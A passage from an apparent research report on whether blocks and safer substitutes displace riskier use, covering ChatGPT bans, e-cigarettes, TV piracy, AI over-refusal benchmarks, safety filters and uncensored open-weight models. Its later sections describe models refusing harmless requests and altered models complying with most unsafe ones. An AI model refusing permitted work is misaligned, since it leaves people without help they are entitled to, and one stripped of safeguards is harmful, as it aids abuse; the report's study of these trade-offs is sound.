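Netskope's figures leave out people who switch to their own phones. Even if many do, a block on work computers may prevent the worst leaks, because moving a spreadsheet of 10,000 customer records to a phone is much harder than retyping a short question.

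### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, four months after its release. The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. It lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Italy's block came suddenly and nearby countries had none, so researchers could compare programmers in Italy with those nearby. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied the records of more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. On the first two working days of the block, Italian users who listed an organisation on their profile were about half as likely as expected to release a new version of their software, but the effect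 then disappeared.

Only about 2.4% of these users made a release on a typical day, so the 50% fall amounted to about 1.2 percentage points. Their other output didn't change significantly.

A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one that used different measures of output. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no significant effect on overall output among more than 36,000 users. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the block. Experienced ones did slightly less routine work, such as resolving reported bugs. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that took them a long time to fix, or just distracting them.

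A later study of the same block, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards. So the published estimates include a large fall in one kind of output, no overall effect, and a moderate fall.

None of these results measures how many people stopped using ChatGPT. Output could have stayed the same because programmers bypassed the block, because they used other AI tools such as GitHub Copilot, which was still available, or because the ChatGPT of 2023 wasn't much help to them.

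Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were getting around the block. Italian Google searches for a common type of circumvention tool rose by 52 points on the first working day and were about 21 points higher on average over the working week. These points measure relative search interest, not the percentage of Italians who searched. Use of one specialised service that is hard to block rose by roughly a tenth. Some people seem to have reacted quickly, but neither measure shows how many reached ChatGPT.

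Circumvention also makes the effect of losing ChatGPT look smaller than it is. If a share *c* of users get round a block and carry on as before, then

measured effect = (1 − *c*) × effect on those who lose access.

If a third of the developers had bypassed the block, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 13% among the rest. Nobody knows how many did. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations prohibit circumvention tools on their devices and networks, so people may have used them mainly at home.

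### ChatGPT in countries without access

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and China has its own restrictions on foreign chatbots. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether scientists in these countries used ChatGPT anyway. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained a program to tell the polished versions from the originals. The polished versions overused words such as "delve".

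The researchers then applied the program to preprints, which scientists post online before a journal publishes them. By August 2023, it detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with access to ChatGPT. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese alternative, didn't open to the public until the end of that month.

The results were less clear in the first two months after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major public rival:

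| Preprints compared | Gap, December 2022 to early February 2023 | Gap, December 2022 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 points | +7.9 points |
| Computing, physics and related fields | −2.1 points | +2.2 points |
| Asian countries where English isn't an official language | −0.7 points | +2.2 points |

A positive number means estimated use was higher in countries without access. None of the early gaps was statistically significant. The program also made mistakes that could account for most of the −2.1. In computing and physics, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of pre-ChatGPT preprints from countries with access and 2.8% of those from countries without it, a gap of −1.7 points.

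The study is good evidence that many scientists got round the restrictions, but weaker evidence that the restrictions were ineffective, because demand may have been much higher in China. If 40% of Chinese preprints would have shown signs of ChatGPT without the restrictions, 22% would mean the restrictions had cut its use almost in half. Bao and colleagues addressed this objection by comparing Asian countries, where scientists often have similar reasons to want help with English. But demand could still differ considerably even between Asian countries such as China and Japan.

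The program detects what was done to the text but can't show who did it. A Chinese author, for example, could have sent her draft to an editor abroad who used ChatGPT. Scientists may also be unusually motivated to get around a block because publishing in English matters so much to their careers. An office worker who wants a quicker way to write emails might give up sooner.

OpenAI tightened its restrictions in July 2024, after continuing to detect traffic from China. The Italian and Chinese studies both cover a period when ChatGPT had few rivals. People have many more chatbots to choose from today, so a similar block would probably prevent less AI use but might move more people to another product.

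### Samsung's ban and its reversal

Samsung Electronics banned ChatGPT and similar tools in May 2023, after staff reportedly uploaded confidential material. According to *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023), one employee shared source code while trying to fix a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to get the minutes written. The company threatened to fire people who broke its security rules, but said the ban was temporary and promised to build its own tools for translating and summarising documents.

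For the next three years, Samsung restricted outside AI services and encouraged staff to use Gauss, its in-house AI platform. It then changed course. Digital Today reports that 2,500 employees tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in April and May 2026 and answered a survey about which they preferred. Samsung decided to give access only to employees who had completed security training.

The division that makes Samsung's consumer devices allowed ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from 12 June. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, reports that the company is keeping Gauss alongside them because it is connected to internal systems. The chip division hadn't yet set a date. But on 21 June, OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that ChatGPT and Codex would be available to every Samsung Electronics employee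 in Korea and to the consumer division's staff worldwide. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung’s chip division is using Claude AI to speed up development*, reports that one of the chip units was also using Claude Code by August.

It is unclear whether the ban failed, because Samsung does not seem to have published figures on how many people used outside chatbots during it, or how many were content with Gauss. The company said it wanted staff to be able to choose the best tool for their work. It also sells memory chips to OpenAI.

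The products had changed as well. Samsung banned chatbots whose developers could train their models on what staff typed, and three years later it approved ChatGPT Enterprise, which has data protection and controls over who can use it. A temporary ban is a reasonable way to prevent leaks until a safer version of the tool exists. But three years was a long wait, since OpenAI had said even before the ban that it would exclude business subscribers' conversations from training by default. Samsung may have had other reasons to wait, such as not wanting its source code on another company's servers at all.

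### Blocking with and without a substitute

Samsung's staff had Gauss during the ban, and people in China soon had domestic chatbots. *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025), a study of Chinese university students, says Chinese products filled the gap left by the government's ban on foreign ones. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) finds that close substitutes from Baidu and Alibaba helped generative AI spread among entrepreneurs in China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable.

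This shows that a good substitute can become popular behind a block, but not whether people would have chosen it without the block or bypassed the block without the substitute. In the preprint study, the gap between countries without access and the rest grew over time, even though Chinese alternatives became available in the second half of the period. But the program can't reliably distinguish ChatGPT's writing from another chatbot's, so some of the later Chinese use may have been legal.

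No published study appears to isolate the difference between a block alone and a block with a substitute. That would require at least four groups of workers: one with only a block, one with only an approved tool, one with both and one with neither. If some firms in the randomised Copilot experiment blocked ChatGPT and others didn't, the researchers could have compared the effect of a Copilot licence in the two sets of firms, provided that they also asked workers about using ChatGPT on their phones.

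There is good reason to expect the combination to work better. Take the analyst who values her time at $45 an hour and faces an expected penalty of $5 for using an unapproved chatbot. The chatbot saves her 20 minutes on a report if she has no approved tool, but only eight if she has a decent one. Suppose getting round a block takes her five minutes.

| | What the unapproved chatbot saves her | Does she use it? |
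|---|---|---|
| No approved tool, no block | $15.00 | Yes |
| Block only | $11.25 | Yes |
| Approved tool only | $6.00 | Yes |
| Approved tool and block | $2.25 | No |

Neither the approved tool nor the block changes her behaviour alone, but together they do. The approved tool reduces what she gains from breaking the rule, so even a small inconvenience stops her. Without it, the block would have to take up more than 13 minutes of her time to stop her.

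This result assumes that the block doesn't change her chance of being caught. If she switches to her phone, where her employer can't see what she does, that chance might fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Her expected penalty would then be $1, and the remaining $2.25 would be enough to keep her using the unapproved chatbot even with both measures in place.

An employer that plans to do both therefore has a reason to introduce the approved tool first. If it blocks the preferred tool first, some people will get used to working on their phones, and the employer will have no network records of whether they stop when the approved tool arrives.

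## Safer substitutes for cigarettes and pirated media

Researchers have measured displacement much more directly for cigarettes and pirated television than for AI. They tracked use of the riskier product itself and used a comparison group of people or programmes to see what would have happened without the safer one.

### Quitting smoking with e-cigarettes

An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales. Because it burns no tobacco, it exposes people to far lower levels of toxic chemicals than smoking does. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, regularly pools the results of trials in which smokers use e-cigarettes to quit. The August 2026 version, summarised in Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, covers 80 studies of 29,861 adults:

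| What people used | Number per 100 who quit for at least six months | Certainty that nicotine e-cigarettes work better |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine e-cigarettes | 8 to 10 | – |
| Nicotine replacement therapy, such as patches or gum | 6 | High |
| E-cigarettes without nicotine | 6 | Moderate |
| Counselling only, or no support | 5 | Low |

The last comparison is the least certain because people knew which treatment they were getting.

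Nicotine e-cigarettes are one of the best substitutes tested for smoking, but at least 90% of people who tried to quit with them failed. Nicotine is addictive in a way that office software isn't, so this failure rate doesn't predict how many people would give up a personal chatbot.

Many of the trials recruited people who wanted to quit. *A Pragmatic Trial of E-Cigarettes, Incentives, and Drugs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, Harhay and colleagues, 2018) is a closer match for an employer that offers an approved AI tool to everyone. It enrolled employees who smoked at 54 American companies unless they opted out, and randomly assigned the resulting 6,006 participants to different kinds of help. Fewer than 20% ever logged in to the trial's website.

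In a trial summarized in MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions*, 1.0% of smokers offered free e-cigarettes quit for six months, compared with 0.1% of those who got only information and motivational text messages, but the trial did not find that the e-cigarettes helped. The most successful group, at 2.9%, had free quitting aids and stood to lose a deposit if they kept smoking. Offering people a substitute they hadn't asked for achieved little, and somewhat less than giving them a direct reason to quit.

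### What makes a substitute close

Patches and gum supply nicotine more slowly than cigarettes and at lower levels. They also leave out much of what people enjoy about smoking, such as holding a cigarette, feeling the smoke in the throat and belonging to a group of smokers. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025), the previous version of the Cochrane review, suggests that e-cigarettes may overcome these limitations. An older product, the nicotine inhalator, also gives people something to hold and puff, but works no better than patches or gum. One possible reason is that people must puff on it continuously for about 20 minutes to get as much nicotine as patches or gum deliver.

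*The Effect of 12-Week e-Cigarette Use on Smoking Abstinence at 1 Year* reports a trial that compared e-cigarettes with and without nicotine, separating the effect of nicotine from that of the smoking ritual. Everyone received counselling. After a year, 23.6% of people given nicotine e-cigarettes hadn't smoked in the past week, compared with 19.7% of those given nicotine-free e-cigarettes and 9.9% of those given counselling alone. The difference between the two kinds of e-cigarette could be due to chance. Fewer than 4% of any group had avoided smoking continuously, so many of those who hadn't smoked in the past week had quit only recently or were going back and forth.

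The pooled trials suggest that nicotine adds about two quitters per 100 people, so the drug and the ritual probably both matter. Similarly, an approved AI assistant may run on the same model as ChatGPT and still be a poor substitute for someone who relies on her conversations saved in ChatGPT.

People may also want a different version of the substitute from the one an authority picks. *Patterns of e-Cigarette Use and Smoking Cessation Outcomes* (Pesola, Myers Smith and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial of 886 people at British stop-smoking services. Half received an e-cigarette starter pack with tobacco-flavoured liquid and were told to buy more liquid in whatever flavour and strength they liked. Of those still vaping a year later, only 37% were using the original device, although nearly all still used the same refillable type.

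Most had also abandoned the tobacco flavour, which the trial had supplied because it was familiar to smokers. After a year, 20% of people still using the tobacco flavour had quit smoking, compared with 37% of those who had switched to other flavours. The researchers didn't assign flavours at random, so people who were already succeeding may have been more likely to try other flavours. Still, an employer could reasonably take this as a reason to approve several assistants and let staff choose.

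### Using both products

In the same trial, 18.0% of the e-cigarette group had quit smoking after a year, compared with 9.9% of the group given nicotine replacement therapy. But 54% of the e-cigarette group were still vaping, three times as many as had quit smoking.

These figures give a rough lower limit of 0.15 for the displacement ratio, counting only people who stopped smoking completely. E-cigarettes produced about eight more quitters per 100 people than nicotine replacement did. They increased the number of people vaping by at most 54 per 100, or less if some of the nicotine replacement group also took up vaping. The ratio would be higher if it included people who cut down without quitting.

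Some people who both smoked and vaped were on their way to quitting smoking. Of those doing both one week into the trial, 24% had stopped smoking by the fourth week, compared with 5% of those who were only smoking. Among people still smoking after six months, breath tests confirmed that 25% of those who also vaped had cut their smoking by at least half by the end of the year, compared with 5% of those who only smoked. People who kept vaping may have been more determined, so vaping may not have caused the whole difference.

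Evidence from outside the trials is less encouraging. *Daily or Nondaily Vaping and Smoking Cessation Among Smokers* compared American smokers who vaped in 2017 with smokers who didn't, matched on recorded characteristics. By 2021, the vapers were no more likely to have quit smoking, and those who vaped only on some days were about five percentage points less likely to have quit. Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. The trials also gave e-cigarettes to people who were trying to stop smoking, whereas some people in this study may have vaped only in places where they couldn't smoke.

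So using both products can be a stage in switching or a lasting habit, and a single survey can't show which. The same limit applies to Gartner's finding that 88% of employees with access to company AI tools also used personal ones. An employer would learn more by asking the same people again six months later.

A Swiss trial shows why a study of switching would need to follow individuals. *E-liquid flavors and nicotine concentration choices over 6 months* reports that, among smokers given e-cigarettes, the share using both products fell from 21% after one week to 16% after six months, while the share who only vaped fell from 66% to 43%. Some participants must have gone back to smoking, given up both or dropped out of the study, so the fall in dual use doesn't by itself show that anyone finished switching.

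### People who never smoked

A safer product can also attract people who would never have used the riskier one. Health organisations worry that children who vape will become addicted to nicotine and may go on to smoke, according to Cochrane's *Vapes help more people quit smoking than other methods*. The trials can't measure this because they enrolled only smokers.

Suppose, for illustration, that vaping does one-twentieth as much harm as smoking. A smoker who switches completely then avoids 95% of the harm of smoking, and it would take 19 new vapers to cancel out that benefit. If one of those 19 went on to smoke, total harm would rise.

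Some of the features that help smokers switch may also attract new users. Fruit was the most popular flavour among long-term vapers in the British trial, but a lung charity quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026) wants action on flavours that appeal to children. Employers face a milder version of this problem. If an employer makes its approved assistant more attractive, some people will switch from personal accounts, but others will start using AI for work they used to do themselves, and any mistakes they make with it are an added risk.

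### When NBC left iTunes

In 2007, the American television network NBC fell out with Apple over pricing. On 1 December, Apple removed NBC's older programmes from iTunes, its online store, while those of ABC, CBS and Fox stayed. Since the dispute had nothing to do with piracy, researchers could use piracy of the other networks' programmes to estimate how much NBC's programmes would have been pirated if they had stayed on iTunes.

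Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010), in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, counted downloads through Mininova, a popular site for finding pirated files. In the two weeks after NBC removed its programmes from Apple's iTunes store, piracy of those programmes rose by 11.4% relative to the other networks', with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4% to 19.4%. No such rise occurred in the same weeks of the following year.

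That came to about 48,000 extra pirated downloads a day, whereas iTunes had been selling about 23,000 NBC episodes a day. Each lost sale therefore led to about two extra pirated downloads, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.4.

A ratio above 1 is possible if the main obstacle to piracy is getting started. Someone who pays for each episode may buy only a few. Once she has learned how to find pirated files, or overcome her moral qualms, every further episode is free and easy to get, so she may download more than she used to buy. Similarly, an employee who loses her approved AI tool might set up a personal account for one urgent task, then use it for many others.

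If the main obstacle to piracy is getting started, people who have begun may continue after the legal option returns. NBC's programmes came back to iTunes in September 2008, and piracy of them fell by 7.7% relative to the other networks' programmes. The fall looks smaller than the original rise, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell. It is compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a tenth, partly because the new television season was starting at the same time.

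Danaher and colleagues also checked whether people bought DVDs instead, and found no change in the Amazon sales ranks of NBC's box sets. A DVD was legal and contained the same episodes, but buyers had to wait for it to arrive and pay for a whole season. For people who had been downloading single episodes, an illegal download seems to have been a closer substitute than a legal disc. Similarly, an employee who loses a chatbot she likes may be more tempted by another chatbot than by an approved tool that works quite differently.

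### When ABC joined Hulu

iTunes charged for programmes that pirates could get for nothing. Hulu, a streaming site, removed most of that disadvantage by showing recent episodes free with short advertisements, and viewers didn't have to wait for a download. On 6 July 2009, it added nine ABC series.

*Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2015) compared nine ABC series that were added to Hulu with 62 series whose availability there didn't change. Over the next four weeks, piracy of the ABC series fell by about 18% more than piracy of the others. With so few series added, the result wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), although shorter periods gave similar estimates that were slightly more certain.

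Even if the 18% figure is right, more than four-fifths of the piracy continued after a free and convenient alternative arrived. Hulu offered only the five latest episodes of each series, so anyone who wanted the whole season still had a reason to download it illegally. Some people may also have disliked the advertisements or been used to pirate sites.

The piracy studies don't establish that free alternatives work better than paid ones, because none of them varied only the price. MESA's *HITS Keynote STREAMING SHARING STEALING* (2016), a set of slides from an entertainment industry event, cites a study in which selling older films on iTunes reduced piracy of them by only 6.5%. But the studies covered different kinds of programme in different years, and Hulu was more convenient as well as cheaper.

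Making piracy harder or riskier also moved some people to legal services. The 2015 paper summarises research on a French law under which repeated piracy could lead to a fine or the loss of internet access for up to a month. Digital music sales rose by 22% to 25% as people became aware of the law. After the American authorities shut down Megaupload, a large file-sharing site, revenue from digital films rose by 6% to 10%. These studies measured legal sales, not how much piracy fell, but they suggest that obstacles can help when people have a legal alternative. Obstacles to using unapproved AI tools would probably also help when people have an approved one.

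### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An episode of NBC's *Heroes* was the same whether someone bought or pirated it, so iTunes had to compete only on price, convenience and legality. Early e-cigarettes delivered little nicotine, but some later ones come close to cigarettes, which hardly changed in the meantime. An approved AI tool has to keep up with rivals that improve every few months, so it can improve as much as e-cigarettes did and still fall further behind.

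Rapid change also makes long trials less useful. If researchers followed employees for a year, both tools might be obsolete by the end. The television studies are a better model in this respect because they needed only four to eight weeks of data.

Who suffers the harm also differs. More than three-quarters of the people killed by smoking are smokers, according to World Health Organization figures cited by Cochrane. Smokers therefore have a strong personal reason to switch if they believe the substitute is safer. But in a 2026 survey reported by The Pharmaceutical Journal, 54% of adults thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking.

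An employee who uploads customer records mostly puts other people at risk, so accurate information about the danger gives her less reason to switch than if she faced it herself. Her case is more like piracy, where the loss falls on the companies that own the programmes. A patient who relies on a general chatbot in a crisis is more like a smoker, because its advice may harm the patient.

The breath tests in the smoking trials measured carbon monoxide, so they could detect recent smoking wherever it happened. But an employer's records usually don't cover what staff do on their phones, so a fall in visits to ChatGPT on its network could mean that staff have switched to the approved assistant or that they now use ChatGPT on their phones.

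## Strict models and less restricted competitors

AI companies can lose people to riskier tools much as employers do. A chatbot built to refuse dangerous requests usually refuses some harmless ones too, and anyone it refuses can easily switch to a competitor's. If enough people switch, the stricter model prevents less harm than its developer would estimate from its own figures.

### The alignment tax

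The alignment tax is the disadvantage of a safer AI system compared with a version built without the safety work. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides it into worse performance, higher development costs and later release. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, uses almost the same list to explain how a safer system could lose to an unsafe one. For users, these disadvantages mean weaker answers, higher prices or a longer wait for the next model. Refusals also inconvenience users, who have to reword their questions or ask them elsewhere.

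Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't sustain a large alignment tax unless everyone has to meet the same standards. But users notice some effects of safety training more than others. Few people would leave a chatbot because its score on a maths test had dropped by one point, but a nurse who asks about a drug overdose notices a refusal immediately.

### What a filter achieves when users leave

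Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers a month, and its developer adds a filter that blocks 80% of them. If nobody leaves, 200 remain. If 10% of users move to a rival without a filter, taking a tenth of the harmful requests with them, the rival gives them 100 harmful answers and the original gives 180. The filter then prevents 720 harmful answers instead of 800.

However, people who want harmful answers have the most reason to leave. If half of 1,000 harmful requests move to a rival that answers them all, and the original service still answers 100 of the rest, the filter prevents only 400 harmful answers. The developer would see harmful answers on its own service fall by 90%, although the total across both services fell by only 40%. The fall it sees would be even larger if more of the harmful requests moved to the rival.

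This assumes that the rival is just as harmful as the original was without the filter. A less capable rival would fail at some of the requests, so more of the filter's benefit would remain. A more harmful rival could eliminate the benefit, as in the earlier example of teenagers leaving a companion chatbot.

Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so even an accurate filter can annoy a lot of people. If a month's million requests include the 1,000 harmful requests, and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it blocks about 10,000 harmless requests along with 800 harmful ones.

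### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two common benchmarks: XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories.

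Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on these and two other benchmarks. Two language models acted as judges and sorted each response into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refused, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that it answered unsafely. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

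| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the rate of answering toxic ones unsafely (*r* = −0.03). Airavata refused harmless prompts most often and still answered more than a tenth of the toxic ones unsafely, while Qwen rarely did either. A model can therefore be fairly safe without constantly refusing harmless prompts.

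The scores don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a refusal, because OR-Bench consists of prompts chosen to look suspicious. The models are also open-weight and well behind the frontier. The two judges agreed about refusals but disagreed substantially about which answers were unsafe.

Despite the lack of correlation, making a particular model stricter can still lead it to refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic reports that in tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Better training can improve both rates, but simply telling a model to be more careful will probably make it refuse more harmless requests as well as more malicious ones.

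The best models now seem to rarely refuse reasonable requests on everyday sensitive topics. Anthropic found very low rates of over-refusal in its own tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model released in June 2026. Most complaints about Fable 5 concerned separate filters that Anthropic had placed around the model.

### Does safety training still reduce capability?

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, notes that the alignment tax had no mathematical definition, although researchers often invoked it. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines one part of it, the safety tax on reasoning, by comparing a model's reasoning performance *J* before and after safety training:

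safety tax = *J*(before) − *J*(after), or zero if performance does not fall.

For example, if a model solves 70% of a set of problems before safety training and 66% afterwards, the tax is four percentage points.

*Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training lowered reasoning models' accuracy on three benchmarks. Training on direct refusals made the models safer than training on SafeChain, another safety dataset, but lowered their accuracy more. The paper concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when developers trained a model to reason before training it to be safe.

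Calling the safety tax "unavoidable" now looks too strong. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several ways to reduce it, such as leaving the parameters that matter most for reasoning unchanged during safety training. Another study it cites got a better trade-off between safety and reasoning by using shorter reasoning examples. But *SAVeR²* (November 2026) proposes another method, so researchers evidently don't consider the problem solved.

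These studies mostly add safety training to a finished open model. A large developer can combine safety training with the rest of the training and correct any loss of ability before release, so its models may lose much less. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they would need the same model without the safety training. Anthropic has "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, so it could publish the comparison.

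### Biologists and security researchers

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with almost all biology requests blocked. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, passed anything they flagged to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it expected many false positives, but that perfecting the filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

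The filter affected some fields far more than others. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A virologist could hardly use the model for her work, though an accountant might never have triggered the filter. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complaining that it blocked "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

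In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. This mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. Fable 5.1 followed in September with fewer interruptions for cybersecurity work, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that its classifiers will continue to block some benign uses. The company accepts this because it believes a single missed request could contribute to a catastrophe.

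Telling a model that you are a professional doesn't necessarily make it more willing to help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt mentioned legal authority, and cited a similar result for explicit authorisation in cybersecurity. Perhaps the models have learned that claims of credentials are often attempts to get around their restrictions. A developer that wants to serve specialists therefore has to verify their identity by some means outside the conversation.

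Specialists can also leave easily, since a security researcher can usually run an open-weight model herself. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. This is the closest thing to public evidence that strictness drives customers away from a leading developer. But Perla describes only what customers wanted, and his company benefits when they use several models.

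Market-share figures would be more convincing, but none seem to isolate the effect of strictness. Fable 5.1 had better capabilities, fewer interventions and a 75% cut in the price of reusing information the model had already processed, so any of these could explain a later rise in Claude's share. A company that routes requests between models could better isolate the effect by checking whether users moved biology and cybersecurity requests away from Claude in June and back after the filters improved, while Claude's share of other requests held steady.

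### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. GPT-4o had a warm style that many people loved, and a reputation for telling users what they wanted to hear. After protests, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In September the company said it might switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

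Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts clear enough to analyse, 7.9% were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to how the model behaved. Only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives, which included switching to another service and finding other ways to keep using GPT-4o. The posts are strong evidence that users complained, but weak evidence that they switched. They don't rule out switching either, because people who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting.

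For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) read 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person considered switching, writing, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini". Lai draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, where dissatisfied people leave, and voice, where they stay and try to change things. Research on other online platforms suggests that people are more likely to protest when they would lose more by leaving. Someone who has spent a year getting used to one model can't take that familiarity to another service.

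Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4o's remaining users partly blamed the newer model's guardrails, which discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. But many posts in both studies were about GPT-4o's style, or about OpenAI taking away the choice of model.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the withdrawal, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimates could be about 100,000 people. The percentage understates demand because only subscribers had got the model back, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out. If one user in 20 were a subscriber, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

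Even 2% would be a small minority, and defaults probably explain much of this. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that around the launch of GPT-5, the share of people using reasoning models each day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison takes this to mean that very few people had ever used the menu to change models. A developer can therefore move most of its users to a safer model by making it the default, which an employer can't do with its staff's personal accounts. The figures don't show how many people left ChatGPT altogether.

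Complaints can also change a product before many people leave. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "preachy" responses. Willison (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologised after an outcry over a safeguard that made Fable 5 less effective at frontier AI development without telling the user. Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. If companies respond this quickly, low switching rates don't prove that users would have kept tolerating the stricter version.

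### Downloads of altered models

People who want fewer refusals can also download an open-weight model that someone has altered to comply with almost any request. In tests reported in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), 20 such models complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unaltered models.

Counts of these models vary widely. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with 43.1 million downloads by September 2025. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), published two months earlier, found 11,598 altered models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The fourfold difference in downloads probably comes from how the researchers chose which models to count. The first study searched for the word "roleplay", for example,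 which also turns up models made for writing fiction.

Neither total measures the number of users. A program on a rented server may download the same model every time it starts, while someone who downloads it once can use it every day for a year. Downloads are evidence of interest, but they don't show whether a person had previously used a stricter chatbot or stopped using it afterwards.

The supply of less restricted models is growing quickly. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. New tools have made these models easier to produce, so demand may not have grown tenfold. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that developers published about 30 applications built on altered models per month in mid-2024 and at least 140 per month by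 late 2025. This growth tracked improvements in ease of installation more closely than the number of models available.

10a Labs classified a quarter of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and the largest category was general-purpose chatbots. Some people evidently pay for fewer refusals, since Venice.ai sells uncensored models alongside ordinary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its customers can use a strict model for most tasks and switch to a permissive one when the strict one refuses, much as office workers combine Copilot and ChatGPT.

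For at least one serious crime, offenders favor less restricted tools. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This shows which tools offenders use, though they may never have tried a stricter service. It also makes the pessimistic version of the filter example more plausible, in which harmful requests move to the rival far more readily than ordinary ones.

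### Do businesses prefer safer models?

Most businesses have little use for a model that never refuses. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website doesn't want it to insult customers or help someone commit fraud. In October 2025, only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, was uncensored, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. OpenRouter may have had its own reasons to avoid such models, but it would probably have offered more than one if commercial demand had been strong.

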